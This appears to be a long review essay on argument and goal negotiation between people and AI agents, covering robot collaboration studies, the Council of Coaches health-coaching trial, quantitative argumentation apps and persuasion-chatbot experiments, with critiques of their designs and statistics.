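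The table compares Fiona with Mary. The F statistic is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them. Azhar and Sklar counted a difference as significant if F was above roughly 6.9, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the choice of robot had no effect.

| Measure | F | Result with Fiona |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent deciding on a route | 55.33 | Longer |
| Time spent carrying it out | 24.25 | Shorter |
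| Distance travelled | 27.32 | Shorter |
| Game score | 15.02 | Higher |
| Trust in the robot | 52.50 | Higher |
| Ease of collaboration | 18.47 | Higher |
| Understanding of the task | 21.36 | Higher |
| Perceived success | 4.31 | No significant difference |
| Effort of communicating | 0.71 | No significant difference |
| Mental demand | 0.18 | No significant difference |

The last two results surprised Azhar and Sklar, who had expected working with a robot that could disagree to be more tiring. Most participants preferred Fiona for both simple and complex tasks. Physical robots travelled farther than simulated ones but finished sooner, which Azhar and Sklar put down to noisy positioning in the arena and poorly calibrated timing in the simulator. Scores hardly differed between the two conditions.

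One of the statements participants rated was that a robot can be a trustworthy collaborator. More trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it, and the survey could not show whether it did.

### Did arguing make the difference?

Fiona could argue, but she also had a computed route, while people working with Mary had to judge distances by eye. Adding a route planner should shorten paths and speed up runs even if nobody discusses its output. A more efficient route may also explain the higher scores, since a robot that wastes less energy can search more rooms.

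A third robot could have distinguished between the two explanations by displaying its route and the cost before the person chose, without any dialogue. If teams with that robot had done as well as teams with Fiona, the planner would have been enough without the dialogue. A fourth robot could have followed its computed route without consulting anyone, to test whether the person's input helped.

This objection applies less to the discussions about images, because a route planner can't identify a treasure. They might have prevented some wrong guesses, but the score combines the effects of all three decisions, so it doesn't separately measure how much these discussions contributed.

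The article describes the participant who accepted Fiona's route but does not count how many others did, and Azhar and Sklar left the detailed analysis of the dialogues to a separate paper. The article also does not report how the routes that people gave up would have performed, so readers cannot tell whether Fiona ever talked someone out of a better plan.

She could have done so without any deception. *An Argumentation-based Dialogue System for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Azhar, Parsons and Sklar, 2013) demonstrated an earlier version in which the robot objected only if it estimated that the person's plan had a higher cost than its own. But the plan with the lowest cost is not always the best way to search. A person might have had a good hunch about a distant room and abandoned it because the robot's route was shorter. The simulator could check this by running both routes after each dispute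 and comparing the scores.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, with help from an AI system that was right 60% of the time. When a language model also explained the answers, people agreed with 89.2% of the correct ones but corrected only 47.5% of the wrong ones. Both figures were the highest of any form of support in the experiment. The robot study lacks this kind of measure. Although the LSAT experiment did not involve dialogue, a robot study could likewise report how often people accepted the robot's route when it was better than theirs and how often they rejected it when it was worse.

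### Checking the statistics

The analysis of the treasure hunt also has a technical problem. The 60 participants each played twice, giving 120 games in four groups: physical or simulated, with Fiona or with Mary. Azhar and Sklar report 116 degrees of freedom for error (120 games minus four groups), which would be correct if 120 different people had each played once. An analysis that matched each person's two games would have had 58 (60 people minus the two groups they were in).

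For the game results, the mistake probably made the test too cautious. Someone who plays well with one robot is likely to play well with the other, and comparing each person's results with the two robots removes that source of variation. If we accept the published figures, F/(F + 116) gives a rough size for each effect. The choice of robot accounts for about 32% of the variation in planning time and 11% of the variation in scores. These estimates are useful because the article plots the averages without giving the numbers.

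The mistake can exaggerate the survey's results. The comparison of trust has 356 degrees of freedom, which implies 360 answers, with 60 people each answering three questions about each of two robots. One person's three answers about the same robot are unlikely to be independent. In the worst case, they are identical, and two of the three add no information. F then falls from 52.50 to about 17 for trust, which is still well above the threshold, and from 18.47 to about 6 for ease of collaboration, which is below it.

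The other problem is that Azhar and Sklar misread the Shapiro-Wilk test, which they used to check whether their data followed a normal distribution. A low p-value in this test is evidence against normality, but they took p < 0.05 to mean that the data were probably normal. By the correct reading, 20 of the 32 samples departed from normality, and the samples they considered doubtful passed the test.

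Their main test can still be reliable with groups of about 30 when the data are somewhat non-normal, and most of the significant F values are far above the threshold. The main results for the games therefore probably hold. The lack of a comparison with a robot that only displays its route is a more serious weakness, because better statistics cannot make up for it.

### Questioning a robot that is offline

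Vasileiou and colleagues tested whether dialogue has a different benefit, helping people understand an agent's explanation. In their game of dialectical reconciliation, a dialogue counts as successful even if the person disagrees at the end. Each of the 97 participants read about a new household robot called Roomie that would not connect to the internet, and asked it why.

Forty-nine people received a single explanation. The other 48 could continue by choosing from four questions or objections, and could stop whenever they liked. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about what was wrong and rated how satisfied they were.

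| Group | People | Test score (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, all participants | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question only | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, several questions | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

Both differences between the main groups were statistically significant. But each test question had four possible answers, so random guessing would give an average score of 1.0. People who received the single explanation scored much lower, which suggests that something led them to wrong answers.

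The introduction may have led participants to choose wrong answers on the test. Participants were told that the app showed Roomie as connected, and that a flashing light suggested the internet port was in use. In fact, the app was out of date and the light meant that the battery was low. The wrong answers on the test included "Roomie was connected to the internet" and "Internet port was in use", which anyone who had not learned the real causes would naturally choose.

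The large gap therefore shows that people learned more when they could ask for more information, but not that they needed an argument to learn it. A longer explanation covering all four faults might have worked just as well, and would be a fairer comparison.

The difference within the dialogue group is harder to interpret because people decided how many questions to ask. Those who asked several may have been more interested or more careful to begin with. People also choose which subjects to discuss. In an experiment in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025), people disagreed with a language model's first answer in 63.9% of the cases they went on to discuss, but in only 23.7% of the cases where they saw its answer without discussing it. Their own first answers were also less accurate in the cases they discussed (53.7% compared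 with 76.7%). Comparing people who talk more with people who talk less, or discussed questions with undiscussed ones, can therefore confuse the effect of talking with the reasons people chose to talk.

Participants had to find out why the robot, Roomie, had a connection fault. They did not have to agree on a plan with it. In Xydis and colleagues' terms, this was close to a one-way system, because participants could question Roomie's account but had no new facts to add.

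A later experiment came closer to a shared decision. In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025), participants discussed with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. In each of up to five rounds, they rated their confidence in the assistant's argument, chose one of three counterarguments, and ranked four possible views of the venue. They still could not write their own counterarguments. The dialogue could end early if the participant and the assistant agreed. The aim was to estimate a person's view from the dialogue so that an agent could adapt to it.

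### Choosing between conflicting goals

A language model can accept objections in a person's own words, so an experiment no longer needs a fixed menu. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. It is the closest recent experiment to a negotiation over goals. Its 131 participants planned a family's afternoon with too little time for everything.

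In a small example of how the system works, a parent wants to take the children to a match (worth 3 points), cook dinner (2) and go shopping (1). The match and dinner are both in the evening, so the parent cannot do both. Fouilhé and colleagues call this pair a minimal unsolvable subset, because the two goals are impossible together but either is possible without the other. Each of these two goals is on its own a minimal correction set, because dropping it makes the remaining goals achievable. The best choice is to drop dinner, which leaves 3 + 1 = 4 points.

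The user chooses which goals the plan must achieve, and the planner looks for a plan that achieves them. Suppose the current plan includes the match and the user asks how to find time for dinner. The system works out that the match conflicts with dinner and replies that the user would need to cancel the match. The user can then cancel it, keep it, or ask something else.

The main task had 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and a 15-minute limit. Participants earned a bonus for getting close to the maximum of 27 points. One group chose questions from a menu and received standard answers. The other could type questions freely or choose from suggestions, and received answers from a language model. In both groups, planning software calculated the conflicts, and the language model only translated between ordinary language and the planner's formal language.

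| | Menu | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average points, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants who reached the maximum | 9 | 10 |
| Average time, in minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in points was not statistically significant. Individual results varied so widely that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 points in favour of the menu to 1.8 in favour of conversation. The conversation group did find the explanations more helpful. They also asked half as many questions, although one typed question could trigger several queries to the planner. For example, when someone asked whether any other goal would fit, the system checked every remaining goal.

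In the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. The menu group showed no significant correlation. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that people who engaged more with the conversation did better. But they didn't assign people to ask more or fewer questions, so it could be that people who tried harder both asked more questions and scored higher.

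Conversation also introduced mistakes. The language model correctly interpreted 91 of the 100 questions checked. Most failures led to unnecessary requests for clarification or to answers given without consulting the planner. Half of the exchanges were a single question and answer, so many people didn't need much of a conversation.

The system had no goals of its own. It wasn't given the number of points each goal was worth, so it could tell users what they would have to give up to keep dinner but couldn't recommend either choice. This makes it hard for the system to push users towards a particular goal, and it also means we can learn little about disagreement from the experiment. Fouilhé and colleagues had built a component for adding new goals in ordinary language, but they switched it off so that everyone would solve the same problem. Participants therefore couldn't propose, for example,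 a takeaway meal after the match.

### When people change the agent's plan

Letting people contest a plan can make it worse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied people using a language-model agent as a daily assistant, with and without their involvement in planning. Involvement lowered plan quality overall, especially in the three tasks where the agent's plan already had a perfect score of 5, but it improved the plan in a task where the original contained a grammar error.

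This pattern is partly a result of the scoring, because people cannot improve a plan that already has the highest score, but they can make it worse. But an agent in use will sometimes have a good plan that a person may not recognise. The operator in the damaged building improved the robot's plan by supplying a fact about the stairs that the robot lacked. An agent that asked why a person wanted a change could look for such facts, and could also point out when the change would break something. Testing this would require comparing free editing with editing in which the agent can object.

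The agent must also be able to recognise when the person is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference between people and models that its title describes. In one of the study's five conditions for human participants, a person deliberated with two language models. Deliberators could write only 50 words over three turns, and the study measured whether each participant's own decision was correct afterwards. The group did not have to agree on an answer. If it had, a model that could not correct its judgment would have been a poor partner, however well it explained itself.

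*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) studied goals that people chose for themselves. The experiment varied three kinds of help from a chatbot: guidance through the process, feedback on what the person wrote, and suggestions. Guidance and feedback reliably improved the quality of the goals and of the if-then plans for carrying them out, while suggestions had a more limited effect.

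Participants could choose any goal, and the chatbots did not help them decide whether it was the right one. The goals improved largely in how specific they were. With this sort of help, the patient in the coaching game might turn "eat healthier snacks" into "if I want a snack at three o'clock, I will eat an apple", but the chatbot would not ask why the patient wanted a snack.

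## Systems in use: health coaches and language-model assistants

The European Union spent about €3.7 million on Council of Coaches, the project for which Snaith and colleagues designed their health-coaching game. *Virtual coaches for the elderly*, the project's entry in the EU's CORDIS research database, describes a group of animated coaches who "might not always agree with each other" and who help older people set personal goals. The project ran for three years and, according to *Council of Coaches* (op den Akker, 2020), ended with a proof-of-concept application and an open-source platform. It also produced several prototypes and a coded version of the game, which is a formal model of goal-setting. Patients used the coaches at home in a trial, but apparently without the game.

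### What became of the coaching game

*A demonstration of multi-party dialogue using virtual coaches* (Snaith, op den Akker and colleagues, 2018) presented the project's first technical demonstrator. It ran two dialogue games, one in which the coaches introduced themselves and their expertise, and the goal-setting game. The paper demonstrated software and did not study patients. The University of Twente's *Council of Coaches technical demonstrator (May 2019)* (2019) shows a later version in a video, where the coaches explain what they can do.

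*Agents United* (Beinema, Davison and colleagues, 2021) describes the platform that came out of the project and how the dialogue game worked in it. One program chooses a topic, such as setting a new activity goal. A second runs the game and lists the legal moves for each coach and for the user. These moves are abstract, for example "propose a goal", so a third program fills them in using rules and the user's data. It might produce set_step_goal(10,000), which it then looks up in a dictionary of phrases to get "How about we set you a step goal of 10,000 steps?" Another coach might add that group activities help people reach their goals. The user answers by choosing from a menu.

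The platform can also run a dialogue more simply, by following a script. Each statement by a coach leads to a few listed answers, and each answer leads to the next statement. Beinema and colleagues say that their coaching application used scripts for introductions and casual conversation, and the game for setting activity goals. They report no user study of this combination, but they mention four research projects that use the whole platform, on touch, speech recognition, robots for autism, and how agents combine speech with gestures.

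Two groups of people used the coaches, but both followed scripts. Kantharaju and Pelachaud, in *Evaluation of Multi-party Virtual Agents*, tested a technical prototype with one group of 20 people for about five minutes each. The other group took part in the home trial.

| Version | How it produced dialogue | Reported use by people |
|---|---|---|
| Technical demonstrator, 2018 | Dialogue games, including the goal-setting game | Demonstration only |
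| Technical prototype tested at two universities | Script with on-screen buttons | 20 people, about five minutes each |
| Functional demonstrator, 2020 | Scripts with listed answers | Home trial over several weeks |
| Agents United platform, 2021 | Scripts, and the game for activity goals | No user study |

The project's plans suggest that the game was meant to go further. CORDIS lists a final technical prototype that would include the autonomous dialogue software and be used in the final demonstration. It also lists an evaluation of the argumentation software, but this was to use dialogues between virtual coaches to show that the games could produce good outcomes without human intervention. The papers on the game, the prototypes, the home trial and the platform do not report any patient using the game to agree on a goal, though the project may have tried this without publishing the result.

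Developers had good reasons to use scripts. University of Twente's *PhD Defence Tessa Beinema* (2021) explains that coaching advice has to be safe and follow health guidelines, and that health experts who are not programmers should be able to write and test the dialogues. An expert can read a whole script before any patient sees it, but checking every conversation that a game might assemble from rules is harder. In *Integrating argumentation with social conversation between multiple virtual coaches*, Kantharaju, Pease and colleagues (2019) identified the further difficulty of making arguments sound like ordinary conversation while keeping the logical form that software needs to evaluate them.

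### The home trial

Hurmuz, Jansen-Kosterink and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a virtual coaching system eHealth intervention*, recruited 51 people in the Netherlands aged 55 or over. The participants wore an activity tracker for a week, then had access to the coaches for four weeks, and could continue for another four. The coaches had 160 dialogues in total. In each, the user read a speech bubble and picked one of the listed answers.

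*Automatic topic selection for long-term interaction with embodied conversational agents* (Beinema, op den Akker and colleagues, 2022) describes scripts in which users could choose a long-term and a short-term activity goal or change an existing one. Users could express disagreement with a suggestion only if the scriptwriter had listed that answer.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| People who used the coaches | 48 of 51 |
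| Average days of use in the first four weeks | 5.3 |
| People who continued into the optional phase | 21 |
| Usability | 51.4 out of 100 |
| Trust in the technology | 4.6 out of 7 |
| Perceived usefulness | 3.4 out of 7 |
| Intention to use the coaches | 2.9 out of 7 |
| Would recommend the coaches | 12 yes, 5 neutral, 30 no |

People trusted the coaches more than they wanted to use them. Forty-four people had a session with the coaches in the first week, 22 in the fourth, and seven in the last week of the optional phase. Of those who continued, ten said they wanted to see whether the coaches had anything new to say, and only two wanted advice on healthy living. The trial's protocol, *User Experience and Potential Health Effects*, included a plan to add content during the trial, but Hurmuz and colleagues found that anyone who explored all the dialogues on the first day had little new to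 read afterwards.

The most common reason for not recommending the coaches, given by 15 people, was that the information was too general. One participant said, "help me with my own situation. I tried, but the dialogues are limited." Two complained that they couldn't ask questions, and one said that the listed answers were sometimes wrong. Six found the conversations childish or patronising.

The formal game would have solved only part of this problem. A patient could have replaced a goal but not given a reason, so someone whose situation didn't match the coaches' assumptions still couldn't have explained this to the coaches.

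A short test had given a more favourable impression. After five minutes with the technical prototype, 80% of Kantharaju and Pelachaud's participants said they would recommend it to friends and family. After several weeks at home, only 12 of 47 people said they would. The groups and the software were different, so the comparison is rough. Still, a new animated coach can entertain people for five minutes, but patients living with a goal need it to be useful for longer.

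The trial had no control group, so it cannot show whether the coaches improved anyone's health. Hurmuz and colleagues report that 41 of 47 people had a clinically meaningful improvement on at least one health measure. But there were about 15 measures and three dates to compare, and for most measures a 25% rise counted as meaningful. With so many chances, some people would probably have improved on something without any coaching.

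One of the two significant changes is also hard to credit to the coaches. Average self-efficacy, which here means how able people feel to manage their own lives, fell from 70.3 to 67.4 during the four weeks when everyone had access. It rose to 71.6 during the optional phase, when fewer than half the participants were still using the coaches. The participants were already fairly healthy, and nearly half had been active for more than two and a half hours a week for over six months.

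The trial is even weaker evidence about negotiating goals, because it measured use, experience and health, but not whether people disagreed with a goal, changed it, or kept to it because it was their own. One participant said that talking to Olivia, the physical activity coach, had made them want to achieve their goals, which is encouraging, but a goal from a good leaflet might have had the same effect.

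### Saying yes when the alternative is goodbye

Beinema and colleagues ran an experiment inside the trial that shows how a menu can produce agreement. Each time someone clicked on Olivia, the software randomly had the coach either suggest a topic or let the user choose one. The researchers recorded 1,011 interactions with 82 people from the Dutch trial and a parallel one in Scotland. The two kinds of interaction were equally long, and users accepted 71.1% of the suggested topics.

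In the first round, however, a user who wanted to talk about something else had to either accept the suggested topic or answer "Goodbye", which ended the conversation. The second round added the answer "I would like to discuss something else." The overall acceptance rate combines both rounds, so it is a poor measure of how often people liked the suggestion.

The same thing could happen with goals. If a patient can only accept "run every evening" or close the app, the records will show many accepted goals and some patients who left, but not that several of those who left would gladly have gone for a walk instead. To measure agreement, a system has to let people disagree and continue, and count how often they do.

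### Argumentation chatbots that people have tried

The coaching game was one of few attempts to connect formal argument with conversation. A survey by Castagna and colleagues lists 19 chatbots that use computational models of argument, some of them described in several papers. The table below counts the chatbots by main purpose and by whether the survey reports an evaluation, usually with users.

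| Main purpose | Chatbots | With a reported evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 8 | 7 |
| Explain | 5 | 3 |
| Inform | 2 | 0 |
| Converse | 2 | 0 |
| Debate | 1 | 1 |
| Not specified | 1 | 0 |

Eleven of the 19 systems in the survey have had some sort of evaluation with people. But none has agreeing on a goal as its main purpose, and most of the evaluated ones try to change what a person thinks about a topic such as university fees or eating meat. One health chatbot includes deliberation among its dialogue types, but the survey reports no evaluation of it. Another health chatbot, part of the CONSULT system for helping people manage their own health conditions, had a pilot study in which users complained that the conversation did not flow naturally.

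Castagna and colleagues report in their survey that Sklar and Azhar later analysed the treasure-hunt dialogues between the players and the arguing robot. Being able to question the robot and get explanations did not significantly improve the team's performance or the person's satisfaction. This makes it more likely that teams did better with the arguing robot because it could plan an efficient route. Sklar co-wrote the survey, so its summary is unlikely to misrepresent the work.

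Castagna and colleagues suggest that there are few of these systems because the field is still young, especially outside Europe, and because computer scientists have been more interested in methods that learn from data. They add a practical reason, which is that a chatbot of this kind needs a stock of arguments, and researchers often had to write the arguments and the links between them by hand.

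The snack example shows how much work that involves. Before a coach can discuss "no snacks", someone has to specify the goal, several alternatives, reasons for and objections to each, and rules for when they apply to a particular patient, and then put all of this into words. If the patient then says that fetching a snack is the only break in a long shift, the coach needs an argument about breaks, which the writer may not have thought of. Scripts have the same problem, and Hurmuz and colleagues mention how long the coaches' dialogues took to write.

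Researchers tried several ways around this. Some programs extract arguments from existing texts, though good arguments on a particular topic can be hard to find. Researchers have also asked many people online for arguments, or had a chatbot collect them by asking users for their objections. One persuasive chatbot let people type freely, then searched its collection for the argument closest to what they had written. If nothing was close enough, it gave a default reply. A default reply is tolerable in a discussion of university fees, but a patient who has explained why a goal won't work needs an answer to that explanation.

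Formal dialogue games have continued to develop for people who already have the knowledge. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) presents a web application in which medical experts with different knowledge make a recommendation together while the game records their reasoning. A user study found that the application met the experts' needs for collaboration. The experts supply the arguments, so nobody has to write them in advance, whereas a health coach that talks to a patient needs arguments of its own.

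### Letting a language model write the arguments

Castagna and colleagues found no argumentation chatbot that generated its own replies, and suggested combining formal argument with large language models. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public web application that combines the two. A user enters a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030". A language model writes arguments for and against it and, if the user wants, arguments for and against those. The model also gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1 for its initial confidence in that argument. A separate formula then calculates the final strength of the claim.

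This differs in two ways from Dung's argumentation frameworks. Arguments can support one another as well as attack, and each one ends up with a degree of strength instead of simply standing or falling. Dejl and colleagues offer three formulas. The one in their example is called DF-QuAD. Let v be an argument's base score, S the combined strength of its supporters and A the combined strength of its attackers. Then

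strength = v + (1 − v)(S − A) if S is greater than A, and

strength = v − v(A − S) otherwise.

Two attackers with strengths a and b have a combined strength of 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), and supporters combine in the same way. The calculation starts with the arguments furthest from the claim and works inwards.

The user can change a base score with a slider, add a supporter or attacker, upload a document, or type new information into a chat window, which the system can turn into an argument. The formula then recalculates the result. This is a fairly direct form of contestability, because an objection visibly affects the decision and the model cannot leave it out.

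A hypothetical case shows how an edit can reverse a decision. A health assistant is considering the claim that a run every evening would be a good goal for a patient, which has a base score of 0.5. The model supplies one supporting argument, that running would lower the patient's blood pressure (0.7), and one attacking argument, that running could hurt the patient's knee (0.4). The assistant recommends the goal if the claim's final strength is above 0.5.

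| Patient's edit | Support | Attack | Strength of the claim | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 | Run |
| Raise the knee argument to 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 | Don't run |
| Add an attacker instead: the patient works most evenings (0.8) | 0.7 | 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.88 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.41 | Don't run |
| Attack the knee argument instead: a doctor has examined the knee and approved running (0.9) | 0.7 | 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.04 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.83 | Run |

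In the second row, the patient knows from experience that the knee is worse than the model's assumption, and moving the slider once reverses the recommendation. In the third, the patient adds a fact that the model could not have had. Participants in the home trial could not correct the model's assumptions or add facts.

But the application concludes only "don't run". It handles one yes-or-no decision at a time, so it cannot suggest a lunchtime walk, which would spare the knee and leave the evenings free. The patient would have to think of the walk and enter it as a new claim. Dejl and colleagues list support for several decisions as future work. For now, the design lets a person defeat a goal but does not help the two sides find a better one, which is the harder part of a negotiation.

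The slider also makes it easy to win an argument without a good reason. A patient who dislikes running could raise the knee argument to 1. That may not matter much, because patients are entitled to refuse a run just because they dislike running. It would matter in the damaged building, where an operator could set "the knocking is only a heating pipe" to 1 and send the robot away from a survivor. A system for shared decisions would need a rule about whose score counts for which kind of argument.

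When an argument concerns a goal, the user has to express both confidence and importance with a single score. A patient may be certain that a nightly run would use up free time but hardly mind, or may be unsure whether it would harm the knee but unwilling to take any risk. Because the score measures confidence, the user has to distort it to show how much something matters. Bench-Capon's framework ranks values separately from facts, though without any degrees.

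The size of the graph is another problem. Dejl and colleagues limit it to two layers below the claim so as not to overload users. With one supporter and one attacker for each argument, the graph has seven arguments, including the claim. But users can ask for up to four of each. At that maximum, the claim has eight arguments below it and each of those has eight more, so the graph has 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 arguments, more than most patients would read.

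The model generates the same number of supporters and attackers for each argument. This may stop it from presenting only one side, but a bad goal will then seem to have as many points in its favour as a good one. Only the scores can distinguish the two, and the model supplies the initial scores too. The graph shows exactly how the result follows from these arguments and scores, but not why the model chose them or what it left out, so the patient can correct an omission only by noticing it.

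Dejl and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the method checked claims about as well as a language model that reasons step by step. They report no user study of the application. It is still unknown whether people edit the graphs, whether their edits improve decisions, and whether they accept a result that goes against their arguments.

### Settling a goal in free conversation

Most people who discuss a goal with an assistant today do so in free conversation, without a dialogue game or a graph. They type what they want, the language model suggests something, and they reply in their own words. A patient can reject a nightly run, mention a knee problem, ask what the run is for, or propose a walk. The assistant can respond to an objection that no designer foresaw. Free conversation gives the person more moves than any of the formal games written for dialogue between a person and a system.

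*The anatomy of a personal health agent* reports an evaluation in which users talked to health-coaching agents based on language models. The users judged the conversations, and three health experts then rated the transcripts without knowing which agent had produced them. The researchers collected both judgments because users can tell whether they liked a conversation but may not notice whether the agent uses sound coaching techniques.

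The experts rated each conversation on six coaching themes and on its tone, the agent's questions, and how well it adapted its help to the person. They also answered the users' questionnaires, which covered topics including motivational interviewing (a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change) and whether the goals were SMART (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). This evaluation examines coaching conversations much more closely than the home trial did, and it compares one agent with another.

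Such ratings still don't show who persuaded whom. "Run for 30 minutes at seven every evening until June" is a specific and measurable goal whether the patient chose it or gave in. Researchers could find this out from the transcripts by recording, for each conversation, who first proposed the final goal, how many of the patient's objections led to a change, and how often the patient dropped an objection without hearing a new reason. The last count would be especially useful because a polite conversation can hide that the patient has stopped trying to argue.

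Agents that write software let people revise plans in a similar way. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has a plan mode in which it examines the files and proposes a plan before changing anything. The user can approve the plan or correct it, giving reasons if they wish. The agent may point out that a correction would break something else, so the two can arrive at a plan that neither had at the start. Usually the user has already set the goal, and the discussion is about how to achieve it. This resembles Chu-Carroll and Carberry's 1995 adviser, except that the user can now discuss almost any part of the plan.

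Free conversation has no commitment stores to record what the parties have agreed. A patient who writes "sounds good" in a chat may be accepting a goal, being polite or ending the conversation. No rule commits the assistant to what it has accepted, so it can accept the point about the knee on Monday and suggest a run again on Thursday.

A designer could add such a record without restricting what anyone says. After each exchange, a separate program could list the current goal, who proposed it, and the reasons and objections so far. It could then ask the patient to confirm the list. A later suggestion that conflicted with the list would need a new reason. The patient with a nut allergy would have to mention it only once, and could check that it was on the list.

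## Persuasion experiments: how far an arguing agent moves people

Persuasion experiments measure how far an agent can move people, but usually not why they moved. A patient who drops an objection while talking with a health coach may have heard a good reason or may just have run out of answers, and most experiments cannot distinguish the two. They also mostly concern opinions on public questions, such as university fees. Before asking how well agents persuade, it helps to know whether people argue the way the formal models assume.

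### Do people choose the arguments the theory favours?

Rosenfeld and Kraus (2015), in *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, compared people's choices of argument with Dung's theory. They first gave 142 people six short conversations and asked what they would say next. In one conversation, a spouse wants to buy an SUV and the other says it is too expensive. The participant answers for the first spouse with one of four arguments: good car loans are available, interest rates will be high, SUVs are safe, or taxes on SUVs are high. Nothing attacks the last three, so they are justified under Dung's rules, meaning that they belong to an extension. The loan argument is weaker because the interest-rate argument attacks it.

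The loan was still the most popular choice, at 37%, while 35% chose the high taxes, which count against buying the SUV but concern its cost. People seem to have cared more about staying on the subject than about choosing an argument that nobody could defeat. Across the six conversations they chose a justified argument 67.3% of the time, and only 8% of people did so every time. That rate is unimpressive, since someone choosing at random would have picked a justified argument about the SUV 75% of the time.

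Real discussions gave a similar result. Rosenfeld and Kraus analysed 64 recorded telephone calls about capital punishment and jury trials, and 72 discussions in which students debated flu vaccination using a list of 40 arguments. In the calls, fewer than 45% of the arguments people used were justified, compared with 40% to 50% of those available, depending on the topic. In the vaccination discussions, fewer than half of the arguments people used were justified, compared with half of those available.

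Dung's theory is about which arguments ought to be accepted, so these results don't refute it. But they are a problem for an agent that uses the theory to predict how a person will respond. Such an agent would expect the operator in the damaged building to give way once the robot had shown that the heating was off, but the operator might just raise a different point.

A model trained on the discussions did better. Its inputs included how closely each argument was connected to the last one, whether it supported what the speaker had already said, and which side the speaker seemed to be on. The person's next argument was among the model's top three guesses up to 76% of the time. In the calls about capital punishment there were 30 arguments to choose from, so three random guesses would have included the right one about 10% of the time.

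Rosenfeld and Kraus then tested the model in 102 new chats about flu vaccination between 204 students. One student in each pair received three suggested arguments at a time from one of six agents.

| How the agent chose its suggestions | Share of the student's arguments that came from them |
|---|---|
| Two predicted arguments and one closely related to the last | 62% |
| Arguments closely related to the last one | 47% |
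| Predicted arguments only | 26% |
| Justified arguments, from the grounded extension | 11% |
| Random arguments | 10% |
| Arguments least related to the last one | 3% |

Suggestions based on the theory did about as well as random ones. Each agent had only 17 chats, but the gap between 62% and 11% is probably not due to chance. The most successful agent largely offered people what they were likely to say anyway, so the popularity of its suggestions doesn't mean they were better arguments.

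### Planning for a particular listener

The same two researchers later built SPA, a persuasive agent that uses predictions of a person's next argument to plan its own. It treats a conversation as a series of uncertain steps and chooses arguments for their expected effect on the final outcome, even when another reply would have a better immediate effect. In two experiments with more than 100 people altogether, SPA persuaded people significantly more often than a baseline agent did, and it did no worse than human persuaders. With so few participants, though, the experiments could have missed a fairly large difference between SPA and the human persuaders.

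Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, also modelled what the listener believes and cares about. In one of their examples, a student who is reluctant to join a programme for giving up smoking may fear losing weight from anxiety or gaining weight from snacking, and a good answer to one fear is useless against the other. Two people can also believe the same facts but care about different ones. A professor asked to support a hospital may respond better to arguments about its cancer research than to arguments about its hearing equipment.

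Hadoux and colleagues' chatbot argued with participants about whether British universities should stop charging students £9,000 a year, and always took the side the participant opposed. To estimate what each participant cared about, the researchers first asked 110 other people to rank 12 concerns, such as fairness and student well-being, and to answer questions about their personality and background. They then trained decision trees on these answers to predict a new participant's ranking.

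The chatbot chose its arguments by Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play board games. The person answered by choosing counterarguments from a menu. Before each reply, the chatbot simulated 1,000 ways the rest of the dialogue might go, including the person's possible objections. It scored each simulated dialogue by how much the person would probably believe its conclusion at the end and how well the arguments fitted the person's concerns. It then made the move with the best score. Choosing a move took between half a second and five seconds.

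A baseline chatbot picked its counterarguments at random. Participants gave their opinion before and after on a scale from −3 to 3.

| | Planned arguments | Random arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 126 | 119 |
| Average change towards the chatbot's side | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Moved towards the chatbot's side | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Moved away from it | 41.3% | 37.0% |
| Did not move | 7.1% | 14.3% |

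Hadoux and colleagues conclude that the planning chatbot was better, because the change in its group was statistically significant and the change in the other group was not. But this does not show that the two groups differed. The averages differ by 0.023 on a scale six points long, and the planning chatbot moved more people in both directions. Hadoux and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are modest.

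In 104 of the experiment's 126 dialogues with the planning chatbot, the chatbot answered every objection the person raised, so it would win under Dung's rules. Yet 37.5% of the people in those dialogues moved away from its position. In the dialogues where the random chatbot answered everything, the average change was 0.203, slightly larger than the planning chatbot's 0.165. A proof that an agent's argument will stand at the end of a dialogue is therefore little help in predicting whether the person will accept it.

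### Watching another agent give way

People may also change their minds because somebody else does. Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues (2018), in *Is Two Better than One*, showed 209 people videos of animated agents recommending films. In one version a single agent gave six arguments, in another two agents shared them, and in a third one agent persuaded another while the participant watched. Before and after the recommendation, participants rated how likely they were to watch the film on a scale from 1 to 5.

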